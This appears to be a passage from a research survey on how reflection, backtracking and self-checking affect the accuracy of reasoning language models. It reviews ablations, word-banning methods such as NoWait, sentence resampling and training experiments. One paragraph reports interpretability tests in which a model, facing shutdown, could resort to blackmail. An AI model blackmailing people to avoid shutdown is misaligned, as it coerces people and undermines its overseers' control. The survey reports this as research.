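| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 34.1% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 37.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 19.1% |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | 24.5% |

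The first-or-third rule saved 24.5% of tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The share of wrong answers rose from 15.3% to 18.2%, an increase of about a fifth. Stricter or looser settings gave results ranging from 12.0% of tokens saved with a one-point loss of accuracy to 40.7% saved with a loss of about eight points.

On average, this ablation agrees well with the counts above. Always stopping at the first answer gave 80.9% accuracy, and 81.2% of the first answers in Qwen3-8B's full traces were right. The match is worse on individual benchmarks. On AIME 2024, stopping early gave 77.9% although 81.7% of first answers were right, perhaps because the detector sometimes stopped the model before it had reached an answer. On OlympiadBench, stopping early gave 76.9%, while 72.7% of first answers were right. The model still writes a solution for the user after it stops thinking, and it may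 complete a partial answer there.

### When later attempts make things worse

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), short for "forest of errors", found that later solutions in a trace replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one. The paper compared the first solution with later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In cases where the first and later solutions were not both right, later solutions turned a wrong answer into a right one 0.9% to 7.1% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time.

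Two results for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 are hard to reconcile. Kang and colleagues found that the model's final answers were 2.9 points more accurate than its first ones, while Jiang and colleagues found almost three times as many harmful changes as helpful ones (15.5% against 5.4%). This may be because a later solution does not always become the final answer. For example, a model might get the correct answer, 720, try a second method that gives 240, and then go back to 720. Jiang and colleagues would count the change to 240 as harmful, but it would not affect final accuracy.

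Both studies found that checking a finished answer seldom corrects a wrong one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labelled the steps in traces from R1 and QwQ to find out why. R1's checks after its first answer corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were changes of format. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong. The models mostly repeated the same reasoning and rarely worked out what had caused a mistake.

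In one geometry problem, R1 noticed that the coordinates in the drawing code gave a whole triangle an area of 81, although the text gave part of that triangle an area of 288. It concluded that the coordinates were only there to draw the figure and started again without them. Repeating the arithmetic would not have exposed the error, because the same coordinates always give 81.

To see whether the models could correct themselves more often, Chen and colleagues took 62 traces in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer and prompted the model to identify the cause of the failure, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers. So models can find more of their mistakes than they do unprompted, but the figure probably overstates how many. The researchers chose answers they knew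 were wrong, and the models might have corrected some of these on any new attempt. Asking a model to explain a failure may also tell it that its answer was wrong, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't give that hint. Chen and colleagues also found that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively, so the poor results for R1 and QwQ may not apply to later models.

Reflection can also fail outside mathematics. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models to write original trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. The models then explained why their failed questions had failed and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but it could not have fallen, because questions that succeeded the first time stayed in the total. The researchers categorised 120 of the initial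 failures, and in 97 of these cases the next question had the same kind of fault. Reasoning models gained no more than the others. However, the models reflected in a separate round after writing their questions, and the language models that judged the questions agreed only moderately with human judges (a kappa of 0.54).

### Checks before the first answer

The studies of mathematics traces above mostly examine what happens after a model reaches an answer. But Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a whole solution. In one of their examples, from a chemistry question, the model gives part of a molecule a mass of 31, writes "Wait", and recalculates the mass as 45 before choosing an answer.

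A method that starts counting at the first candidate answer misses this repair. That answer already uses the corrected mass, so the method counts the check as part of a good first try rather than as reflection. If the answer is right, later reflection can only confirm it or make it wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 traces, 40 contain a serious mistake in the working. The model repairs 25 of these before it states an answer, so 85 first answers are right. Later reflection corrects three more and spoils one. Comparing first and final answers would show a gain of two percentage points from checking, when the full gain was 27.

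Nobody has measured the real figure this way, but Lee and colleagues show that explicit corrections in a model's reasoning tend to be improvements. Where a later step contradicted or corrected an earlier one, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of their replacements. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). These figures are less certain than they look, because one language model identified the corrections and another judged whether each step was right. The figures also imply that many corrections replaced a correct step.

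Correcting a wrong step does not always correct an answer. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of wrong steps did not contribute to any answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% contributed to a right answer, and only 14.4% to a wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that checking works better early on. From the first to the last solution in Qwen3-8B's traces, the number of reflections fell by 62.5%, and the remaining ones were shallower and more often unfinished. The researchers also inserted prompts telling the model that its earlier work contained an error. During the first solution, the model fixed the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it mostly either made what they call a fake correction (64.2%), changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic, or changed nothing (31.1%). The model may correct fewer errors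 later because it has built more work on the mistake by then. In a related test, correcting the mistake at the root of a chain slowed the appearance of new errors, but correcting only its consequences did not.

Kang and colleagues found that training on traces with more reflection mainly improved first answers. Better checking before the first answer could have been part of the reason, so high accuracy on the first try is not evidence against self-checking.

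### Behavioral Lift and recovery

Another approach ignores candidate answers and compares traces that contain a behaviour with traces that don't. Nyandwi and colleagues did this with their 15,282 labelled traces from 15 models. They define the Behavioral Lift of a behaviour $b$ as

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

Text-only models were right in 71.3% of traces with self-correction and 58.9% of traces without it, a lift of 12.4 points. The lift was almost zero for hypothesis testing and negative for uncertainty acknowledgment, which means expressing doubt or confusion.

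These comparisons mix easy questions with hard ones. To hold difficulty constant, the researchers also had both the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. For each problem where a behaviour appeared in only some of a version's attempts, they subtracted the accuracy of the attempts without it from the accuracy of those with it, then averaged the differences for that version.

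| Behaviour | Lift, text-only models | Lift, vision-language models | Same problem, reasoning Qwen3-4B | Same problem, ordinary Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +20.1 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | −13.9 | −16.1 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Confidence calibration | +79.6 | +72.2 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

All figures are in percentage points. When the reasoning model's answers to the same problem are compared, self-correction looks much more useful and expressing doubt no longer looks harmful. This is what one would expect if hard problems prompt both behaviors. Part of the change may also come from looking at one model on one benchmark instead of many.

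The figures for "confidence calibration" are the least trustworthy, because GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it assigned the label. The label should often apply to wrong answers too, since a model that expresses doubt about weak reasoning is well calibrated, but GPT-4o gave it to only 0.6% of the wrong traces from text-only models. These models may almost never have been suitably unsure when they were wrong, but it seems at least as likely that GPT-4o based the label partly on whether the answer was correct. Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove this bias, because GPT-4o still knew which attempts had succeeded.

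Self-correction also mattered less in larger models. In vision-language versions of Qwen3 on visual math problems, the lift from self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. The lift was still 14.1 points for seven leading models on GPQA-Diamond, but in that test GPT-4o could label only the models' visible responses.

Self-correction can only help a trace that has gone wrong, so Nyandwi and colleagues also measured a recovery rate. GPT-4o marked each trace for seven kinds of failure, such as an invalid inference or a misread question, and

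$$\text{Recovery} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{at least one failure})$$

On MATH-500, reasoning models recovered in 40.8% of traces that contained a failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across 14 subjects, the rates were 16.8% and 6.3%. Ordinary models did better on the logic benchmark LogiQA2, recovering in 24.5% of such traces, compared with 11.1% for reasoning models. Among all traces with a failure, those that contained self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those that didn't. This gap is far larger than the one across all traces, which suggests that self-correction matters mainly once something has gone wrong.

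However, "recovery" here by definition includes every lucky guess, one of the seven failures, in which a model reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. A calculation from the paper's accuracy, recovery and lucky-guess rates suggests that lucky guesses make up about two thirds of the recoveries on MATH-500 and more than three quarters on LogiQA2. Without them, the ordinary models' advantage on LogiQA2 almost disappears, but the reasoning models' advantage on MATH-500 remains. Both groups therefore correct far fewer mistakes than the published recovery rates imply, though reasoning models seem better at it in mathematics.

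### Why the correlations mislead

Models backtrack more when a problem is hard or an attempt is going badly, so traces with a lot of backtracking will end in wrong answers more often, even if every backtrack helps.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million reasoning traces for points where a model drops one strategy for another. The traces came mostly from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models that they had briefly trained with reinforcement learning. About 6.3% of traces contained such a shift. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of traces with a shift reached the correct answer, compared with 16.44% of those without.

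But that model worked on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. About 83% of its shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift. The overall gap mostly reflects how common shifts were on that puzzle. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often than those without.

On mathematics alone, traces with a shift in strategy were correct 18.35 percentage points less often than traces without one. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 points, so differences between problems accounted for more than half of the original gap. Shifts may not have caused the remaining 8 points either, since a model is more likely to change strategy in an attempt that has already gone wrong.

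Correlation can also make a behaviour look more useful than it is. A judge who knows that an answer is right may be more likely to call a change of mind a correction. An attempt that is already on a promising path may be more likely both to catch a mistake and to reach the right answer, without the first causing the second. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing attempts at the same problem does not rule this out.

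The two papers therefore reach opposite results on the same benchmark, even though both hold the problem fixed. Self-correction is associated with a gain of about 27 points in Qwen3-4B, while a change of strategy is associated with a loss of about 8 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Differences between the models or between the behaviours could explain the disagreement. Qwen3-4B is a fully trained reasoning model, whereas the smaller model's training raised its MATH-500 score only from 31% to 35%, and it may have had no better strategy to change to. Self-correction also differs from a change of strategy because a model can correct a slip without giving up its approach.

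Deliberately changing the behaviour gives better evidence, and both papers include a simple experiment of this kind. Nyandwi and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. Constant doubt can evidently do some harm itself, although the prompt also changed other features of the traces. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran their mathematics problems a second time with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Cued reconsideration was therefore associated with better answers, even though the same model's spontaneous changes of strategy were associated with worse ones. Some of the gain may come simply from having a second attempt.

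## What happens to accuracy when reflection is blocked while the model writes?

Researchers can try to block reflection by stopping a model from writing the words that usually introduce it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, and concluded that explicit self-reflection is not essential for advanced reasoning. The large models they tested did about as well on competition mathematics with these words blocked as without the block. However, the benchmarks were too small to rule out a moderate loss in accuracy, and the models still did at least some checking in other words.

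### How the ban works

NoWait needs no training and has three steps:

1. Choose the words. Wang and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, an RL-trained model from Alibaba, 32 times on AIME 2025 and picked out frequent words in its traces. The final list has 17 words. It includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", but also ordinary words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any".
2. Find the tokens. The spellings "wait", "Wait" and "WAIT" are separate tokens. For each model, the researchers collected every token that contained a listed word, then removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh".
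3. Push down the scores. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. NoWait replaces the scores of the banned tokens with a large negative number.

The scores determine how likely each token is. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, then

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Giving a token a very low score makes its probability almost zero, and the remaining tokens share the lost probability in proportion to their own. Suppose the next token is "Wait" with probability 0.6, "So" with 0.3 and "Therefore" with 0.1. If "Wait" is banned, "So" rises to 0.75 and "Therefore" to 0.25.

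*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a more precise rule for words that span several tokens. If "Alternatively" consists of three tokens, the program blocks the third only when the model has just written the first two.

NoWait's ban is an imprecise way to remove reflection. It can block ordinary words, since "know" contains "now" and "many" contains "any", and the extent of this depends on how thoroughly the researchers removed false matches. It also misses checks phrased in other words. It would not have stopped the first check in the number puzzle if the model had written "Did I use everything?"

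### Accuracy with and without the banned words

Wang and colleagues compared NoWait with normal reasoning and with NoThink, an earlier method that tries to skip reasoning altogether. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of NoThink that starts the trace with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and then closes it.

| Model | Benchmark | No ban | NoWait | Tokens saved by NoWait | NoThink |
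|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.25% | 95.50% | 30% | 72.50% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.33% | 71.33% | 16% | 46.67% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 68.00% | 31% | 40.00% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.00% | 96.00% | 29% | 80.83% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2024 | 70.00% | 69.33% | 26% | 34.67% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.33% | 62.67% | 23% | 31.33% |
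| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.50% | 96.67% | 13% | 59.50% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.33% | 83.33% | 16% | 25.33% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 64.44% | 14% | 20.00% |

NoWait raised accuracy in five of the nine comparisons and lowered it in four. NoThink lowered it in all nine, often by more than half. Part of the difference comes from the token limit, which was 10,000 for NoThink and 32,768 for the other two conditions. QwQ-32B averaged 7,980 tokens on AIME 2024 under NoThink, so it probably hit the limit fairly often. But Qwen3-32B averaged only 2,511 tokens on the same test, down from 12,720, so the limit explains little of its drop in accuracy from 81.33% to 25.33%. These models clearly need most of their reasoning, even if they can do without the words on NoWait's list.

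Blocking reflection may even raise accuracy in some cases. Wang and colleagues counted a trace as wrong if it reached the token limit before finishing, so a model that stops repeating itself can score higher just by reaching an answer.

### How much of this is noise?

AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues report running each benchmark five times, which gives 150 answers per condition. If every answer had an independent 70% chance of being right, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its random error) would be

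$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{150}} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 points. This is an upper limit on the error from one set of runs to the next, because a model reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. Suppose it always solves 18 of the 30, never solves six and has an even chance on the other six. Its average is still 70%, but only six questions vary between runs, and the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

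The difference between two conditions contains the random error of both. Its standard error is up to 5.3 points, or 2.6 in the example with 24 predictable questions. QwQ-32B's loss of 2.0 points on AIME 2024 and its gain of 1.3 on AIME 2025 are both smaller than either standard error. These results are not evidence of a change, but they would also be unsurprising if the ban really lowered the model's accuracy by three or four points.

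Across the six AIME comparisons in the table, NoWait raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points, with a standard error of up to about 2.2 points. (One score, 64.44%, is impossible with five runs of 30 questions but possible with three, and this calculation allows for that.) An average loss of more than about four points is therefore unlikely for these three models on these questions, but a smaller loss is quite possible.

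The evidence of harm is stronger for questions about images and video. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking fell from 34.75% to 27.50% on EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning over pictures and text, losing about a fifth of its correct answers. QvQ-72B-Preview fell from 32.00% to 28.00% on the same test. Accuracy dropped in all eight image comparisons and one of the two video comparisons, while the other video score rose by 0.06 points. If the ban had no effect and each result were a coin flip, nine or more drops out of ten would happen about 1% of the time. The comparisons are not fully independent, since they come from only two models. Even so, the abstract's phrase "without compromising model utility" is too generous.

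### Narrower bans and tighter limits

Ding and colleagues blocked a shorter list, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "okay", in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Scores fell on four of six mathematics benchmarks and rose on two. The mean of the six went from 41.5% to 40.9%, and the model wrote about a third fewer tokens. (The averages printed in the paper, 43.9% and 44.0%, do not match its individual scores.)

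But this model had a limit of 8,192 tokens. Without the ban, it averaged 7,410 tokens on AIME 2024, so many traces must have hit the limit. It scored 21.8%, compared with 31.7% in a separate study that allowed it about 32,000 tokens. A ban that shortens traces can help more of them finish within a tight limit, which could hide some of the harm it does to accuracy.

The paper's error analysis is consistent with this. Failures from excessive reflection or running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37% under the ban, yet accuracy on MATH-500 dropped slightly, from 79.2% to 77.7%. If those percentages are shares of the wrong answers on MATH-500, then errors with other causes rose from about 3% of all answers to about 14%, which would have roughly offset the reduction in reflection and token-limit failures.

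Ding and colleagues also show how a model can get stuck repeating "wait". They took 100 traces that contained no "wait" and inserted one. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. Blocking the first "wait" may therefore prevent a run of them.

A more selective approach is to block only the reflections that seem redundant. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for reflections that merely affirm what the trace has already established. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the first words of these reflections tended to have lower probabilities than those of other reflections, so the researchers blocked "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 blocks "wait" even when the model is fairly likely to write it,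 and allows it only when the model is almost certain to.

| Model | AIME 2024, no ban | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.9 | Change at 0.9 | Tokens saved at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7% | 27.5% | 28.3% | −3.4 | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.8% | 57.1% | 47.1% | −3.7 | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.4% | 72.1% | 66.3% | −4.1 | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.3% | 77.5% | 76.7% | −1.6 | 8% |
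| Qwen3-32B | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | −1.6 | 9% |

Liu and colleagues report saving 8.4% to 18.7% of tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, averaged over AIME 2024 and three easier benchmarks. However, those figures use thresholds that vary by model and were apparently chosen after seeing the results. When the threshold was 0.9 for all five models, each lost accuracy on AIME 2024 and on the four-benchmark average. The mean loss on AIME 2024 was 2.9 points, with a standard error of up to 1.8, so the loss is probably real but small. Individual scores are much less reliable. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 7B model scored 52.1%, 57.1%, 50.8%, 53.3% and 47.1%, and there is no good reason for it to peak at 0.3.

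It is also hard to know which reflections are redundant. The paper opens with a problem about arranging three maths books and five English books on a shelf, with each group kept together. It marks one "Wait" in the trace as a self-affirming reflection, and shows that in three out of four alternative continuations the model went straight to the result, 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320. That result is wrong. Either group can come first, so the correct answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. The supposedly redundant reflection was confirming a mistake, and a better check at that point could have caught it.

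How much reflection a ban on "wait" covers depends on which words are counted as reflection. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" made up 97.2% of the reflections detected in R1's traces, but most of the other terms on the paper's list were rare, such as "re-examine". Ding and colleagues' list included "but" and "maybe", and "wait" made up only 37% of their matches.

### Why distilled models may lose more

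NoWait reduced accuracy much more in the smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to reason by distillation. The 4B, 8B and 14B models each lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. On the easier AMC 2023, their losses were similar to those of Qwen3-32B. The AIME 2025 losses are too large to dismiss as noise, since they occurred in all three models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that removing the words disrupts distilled models' reasoning because these models depend on the structure of the traces they learned from. This is plausible, but the distilled models were also smaller than Qwen3-32B, and smaller models may depend more on their checks. Among the 32B models Liu and colleagues tested, the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points at the 0.9 threshold, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B lost 1.6 each. This difference supports the distillation explanation, but it is well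 within the noise.

The size of the loss suggests that the ban does more than remove late reflection. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by only 5.8 points. If banning a few words lowers such a model's accuracy by twice as much as cutting all its later reflection, the ban must also harm the work that leads to the first answer. It might prevent useful local checks, or force the model into wording that was rare in its training data. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which presents a rival method for shortening traces, also warns that NoWait can disrupt reasoning.

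### Checking without the banned words

NoWait's results don't show that reflection is unnecessary if models still reflect under it, and Wang and colleagues give an example in which one does. On an AMC 2023 problem, Qwen3-32B normally derived essentially the same algebra five times, with phrases such as "let me check again" in between. Under NoWait, it rejected one root of an equation as invalid, then substituted its solution back into both original equations. Both steps are self-verification by the definition in the first section. The researchers say that NoWait does not prohibit self-reflection and only leads models to skip unnecessary reflection.

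Liu and colleagues saw similar substitutions. At one point in the bookshelf trace, the model double-checked its reasoning in all four continuations. One began with "Wait" and another with "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake". If "Wait" had been blocked, the model would probably have used the other phrase.

In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, shortening the trace seems to have removed more than repetition. QvQ-72B-Preview was asked how a pendulum's energy changes in a video. Its normal trace covered several physical explanations in 2,119 tokens. The NoWait trace reached the same answer in 445 tokens, but the excerpts in the paper only describe what the woman in the video does and never mention energy. The paper presents the shorter trace as more direct reasoning, but the answer could equally be a guess.

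Two examples aren't enough to tell how common either outcome is. Researchers would need to label the remaining checks and backtracks in NoWait traces, using a judge that doesn't rely on the banned words, and separate different uses of the same word. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" before a sudden jump in the probability of the answer from one after it. The model is often still revising its approach before the jump and is usually rechecking afterward. Blocking "wait" before the jump could therefore prevent a correction, while blocking it afterward would mostly save tokens, and an average over both could easily show no change in accuracy.

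### Replacing one sentence at a time

Banning words affects the whole trace, so it cannot show which reflections mattered. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested single sentences. They used 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. To measure each sentence's effect, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then compared the two sets of final answers.

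A new continuation may begin by making the same point in other words. The researchers therefore kept only those whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ the final answers with and without $S_i$, then

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose 80% of continuations with the sentence give the answer 19 and 20% give 20. Without the sentence, 30% give 19 and 70% give 20. The sentence's importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

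Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence on the answer than those containing recalled facts or calculations. The uncertainty category includes both backtracking and expressions of confusion. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. In sentence 12 it decided to recheck this, and in sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead. The chance of a right final answer had been falling since sentence 6, but it jumped at sentence 13. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and found that the first 6 takes only three binary digits (110), because the leading zero in 0110 doesn't count.

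An older method, which interrupts the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately, would have missed the importance of sentence 13. At that point the model had only chosen a new approach, so it still could not give the right answer. This method makes calculations seem to matter most, even when an earlier change of plan made them almost inevitable.

These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that over 90% of reflections confirm an earlier answer, because Bogdan and colleagues excluded most late confirmation. They left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Changing course can matter a great deal before the answer is settled, even if rechecking it afterward can matter very little. The evidence that changing course matters comes from one distilled model and ten problems, all chosen because the outcome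 was uncertain.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that when a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model often makes the same point again later. They therefore resampled each time the point came back, and defined the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds needed to get rid of it. In their main tests, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had information it could use for blackmail. Statements of a plan were hard to remove and had a relatively large effect on what the model did, while statements about its own survival were easy to remove and had almost no effect. A check in a mathematics trace might also reappear, in which case deleting it once would understate its importance.

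The same researchers found that the method used to edit a trace can change the result. In the blackmail tests, handwritten insertions had no immediate effect 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model generated at that point. The pattern reversed on mathematics problems, with 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for the model's own. NoWait also makes a model produce text it would not normally write, so its results may partly reflect the unfamiliar wording.

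### Steps that hardly affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much a model uses each step when it answers. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer from its full trace. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. Let $p_{cs}$ be the recorded probability, where $c$ is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if not, and $s$ is the same for the step itself. The True-Thinking Score is

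$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\,|p_{11} - p_{10}| + |p_{01} - p_{00}|\,\bigr)$$

The second term matters for self-verification because a check may help only when the earlier work contains errors. Suppose that when the earlier work is sound, the probability is 0.95 whether or not the check is intact, but when it contains errors, the intact check raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60. The check's score is ½(0 + 0.40) = 0.20. Deleting the check only from correct traces would make it look useless.

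Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or lower. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, so reflection is not the only kind of step that can have little effect. But some were self-verifications, and in certain cases a model wrote out a correct check of a corrupted result and still gave the wrong answer.

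The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had it answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy. As with any edit to a finished trace, though, the remaining text could include results that the deleted steps had helped the model find. The score also relies on forced answers, which undervalue a change of direction, as the binary example shows, and changing numbers has no effect on a sentence like "let me try another method", which contains none.

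Lee and colleagues found that their text graphs were a poor match for the Thought Anchors scores computed by hiding a sentence from the model. The planning and backtracking results come from resampling instead, and Bogdan and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two methods, averaging 0.20 across traces and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The mismatch therefore doesn't undermine the resampling results. But it is a problem for anyone who edits traces by reading them, because deleting the sentence that appears to check an answer may leave in place whatever the model relied on.

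## What happens when the behaviours are added to or left out of training?

To test whether a model needs reflection to become good at reasoning, researchers change what models are trained on and compare the results. Blocking words or cutting a trace short only shows how much an already trained model depends on reflection when it answers.

### Two models under the same training

Gandhi and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models trained on Countdown, the game behind the number puzzle in the first section. A correct answer earned one point and the right format earned a tenth of a point. Both models scored poorly at first. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

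To see how the models differed, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in their responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target number. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama did. Even Llama-3.1-70B, more than twenty times as large, did little backtracking. This could explain Llama's poor result, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours that appear in successful attempts.

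But Qwen and Llama also differ in other ways, including their training data, so the researchers changed the behaviours directly. Before reinforcement learning, they briefly fine-tuned each model on 1,000 example responses to Countdown problems, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples that contained reasoning, following instructions to use certain behaviours and avoid the others.

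| Priming examples | Llama after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Backtracking, alone or with other behaviours (five datasets) | Large gains, matching or exceeding unprimed Qwen |
| Empty chain of thought | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, as many as in the dataset with all four behaviours | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviours, but only wrong solutions | Same as with the ordinary all-behaviours dataset |

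The two controls without reasoning show that Llama did not improve just because it was fine-tuned first or learned to write longer responses. The results from priming with wrong solutions show that it did not improve by learning correct answers from Claude either. Priming with an empty chain of thought also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

These controls contain no reasoning, so they don't show whether ordinary linear solutions would have helped. All five behaviour datasets included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification or subgoals would have been enough without it. Changes during reinforcement learning offer some evidence about which behaviours mattered. When Llama had learned all four, this training strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoals and working backwards. However, subgoals and working backwards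 persisted when each was paired only with backtracking.

In a better-controlled experiment, Gandhi and colleagues sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into those that showed the four behaviours and those that hardly did. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions with a line of thought and an answer, producing 8.3 million tokens per set. They then gave Llama extra pretraining on one set or the other, followed by the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama matched Qwen after pretraining on the behaviour-rich set but improved little after pretraining on the other. Both sets contained reasoning written by the same model in the same format, so neither the format nor Qwen's writing style explains the difference. However, the source documents differed, and the researchers instructed Qwen to include the behaviours only in the behaviour-rich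 set.

Early in its training, Qwen wrote explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. It was still searching and comparing results with the target, but counting marker words would not detect this.

### Why perfect solutions may not teach backtracking

Textbook solutions contain no dead ends, so a model trained only on them never sees how to leave one. Wei and Kim (2026) proved in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that this gap in training can make a very large difference in a simple setting. They treat reasoning as a walk through a maze, where $W$ branches lead off from a fork and one of them ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of $K$ stages, and each stage has $L$ parallel paths between its two ends.

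The model begins with a map of the maze and chooses evenly among the available paths. Fine-tuning on perfect routes teaches it to keep going forward. If it enters the wrong branch, it reaches a dead end and has to return through all $K$ stages. At the near end of each stage, one path leads back towards the fork and $L$ lead forward into the stage again. The perfect routes never include this situation, so the model still chooses evenly and keeps retreating with probability

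$$P(\text{keep retreating}) = \frac{1}{L+1}$$

Once the model turns forward, its trained behaviour leads it straight back to the dead end. Escaping requires taking the unlikely step about $K$ times in a row, so the expected length of the walk grows in proportion to $W L^K$.

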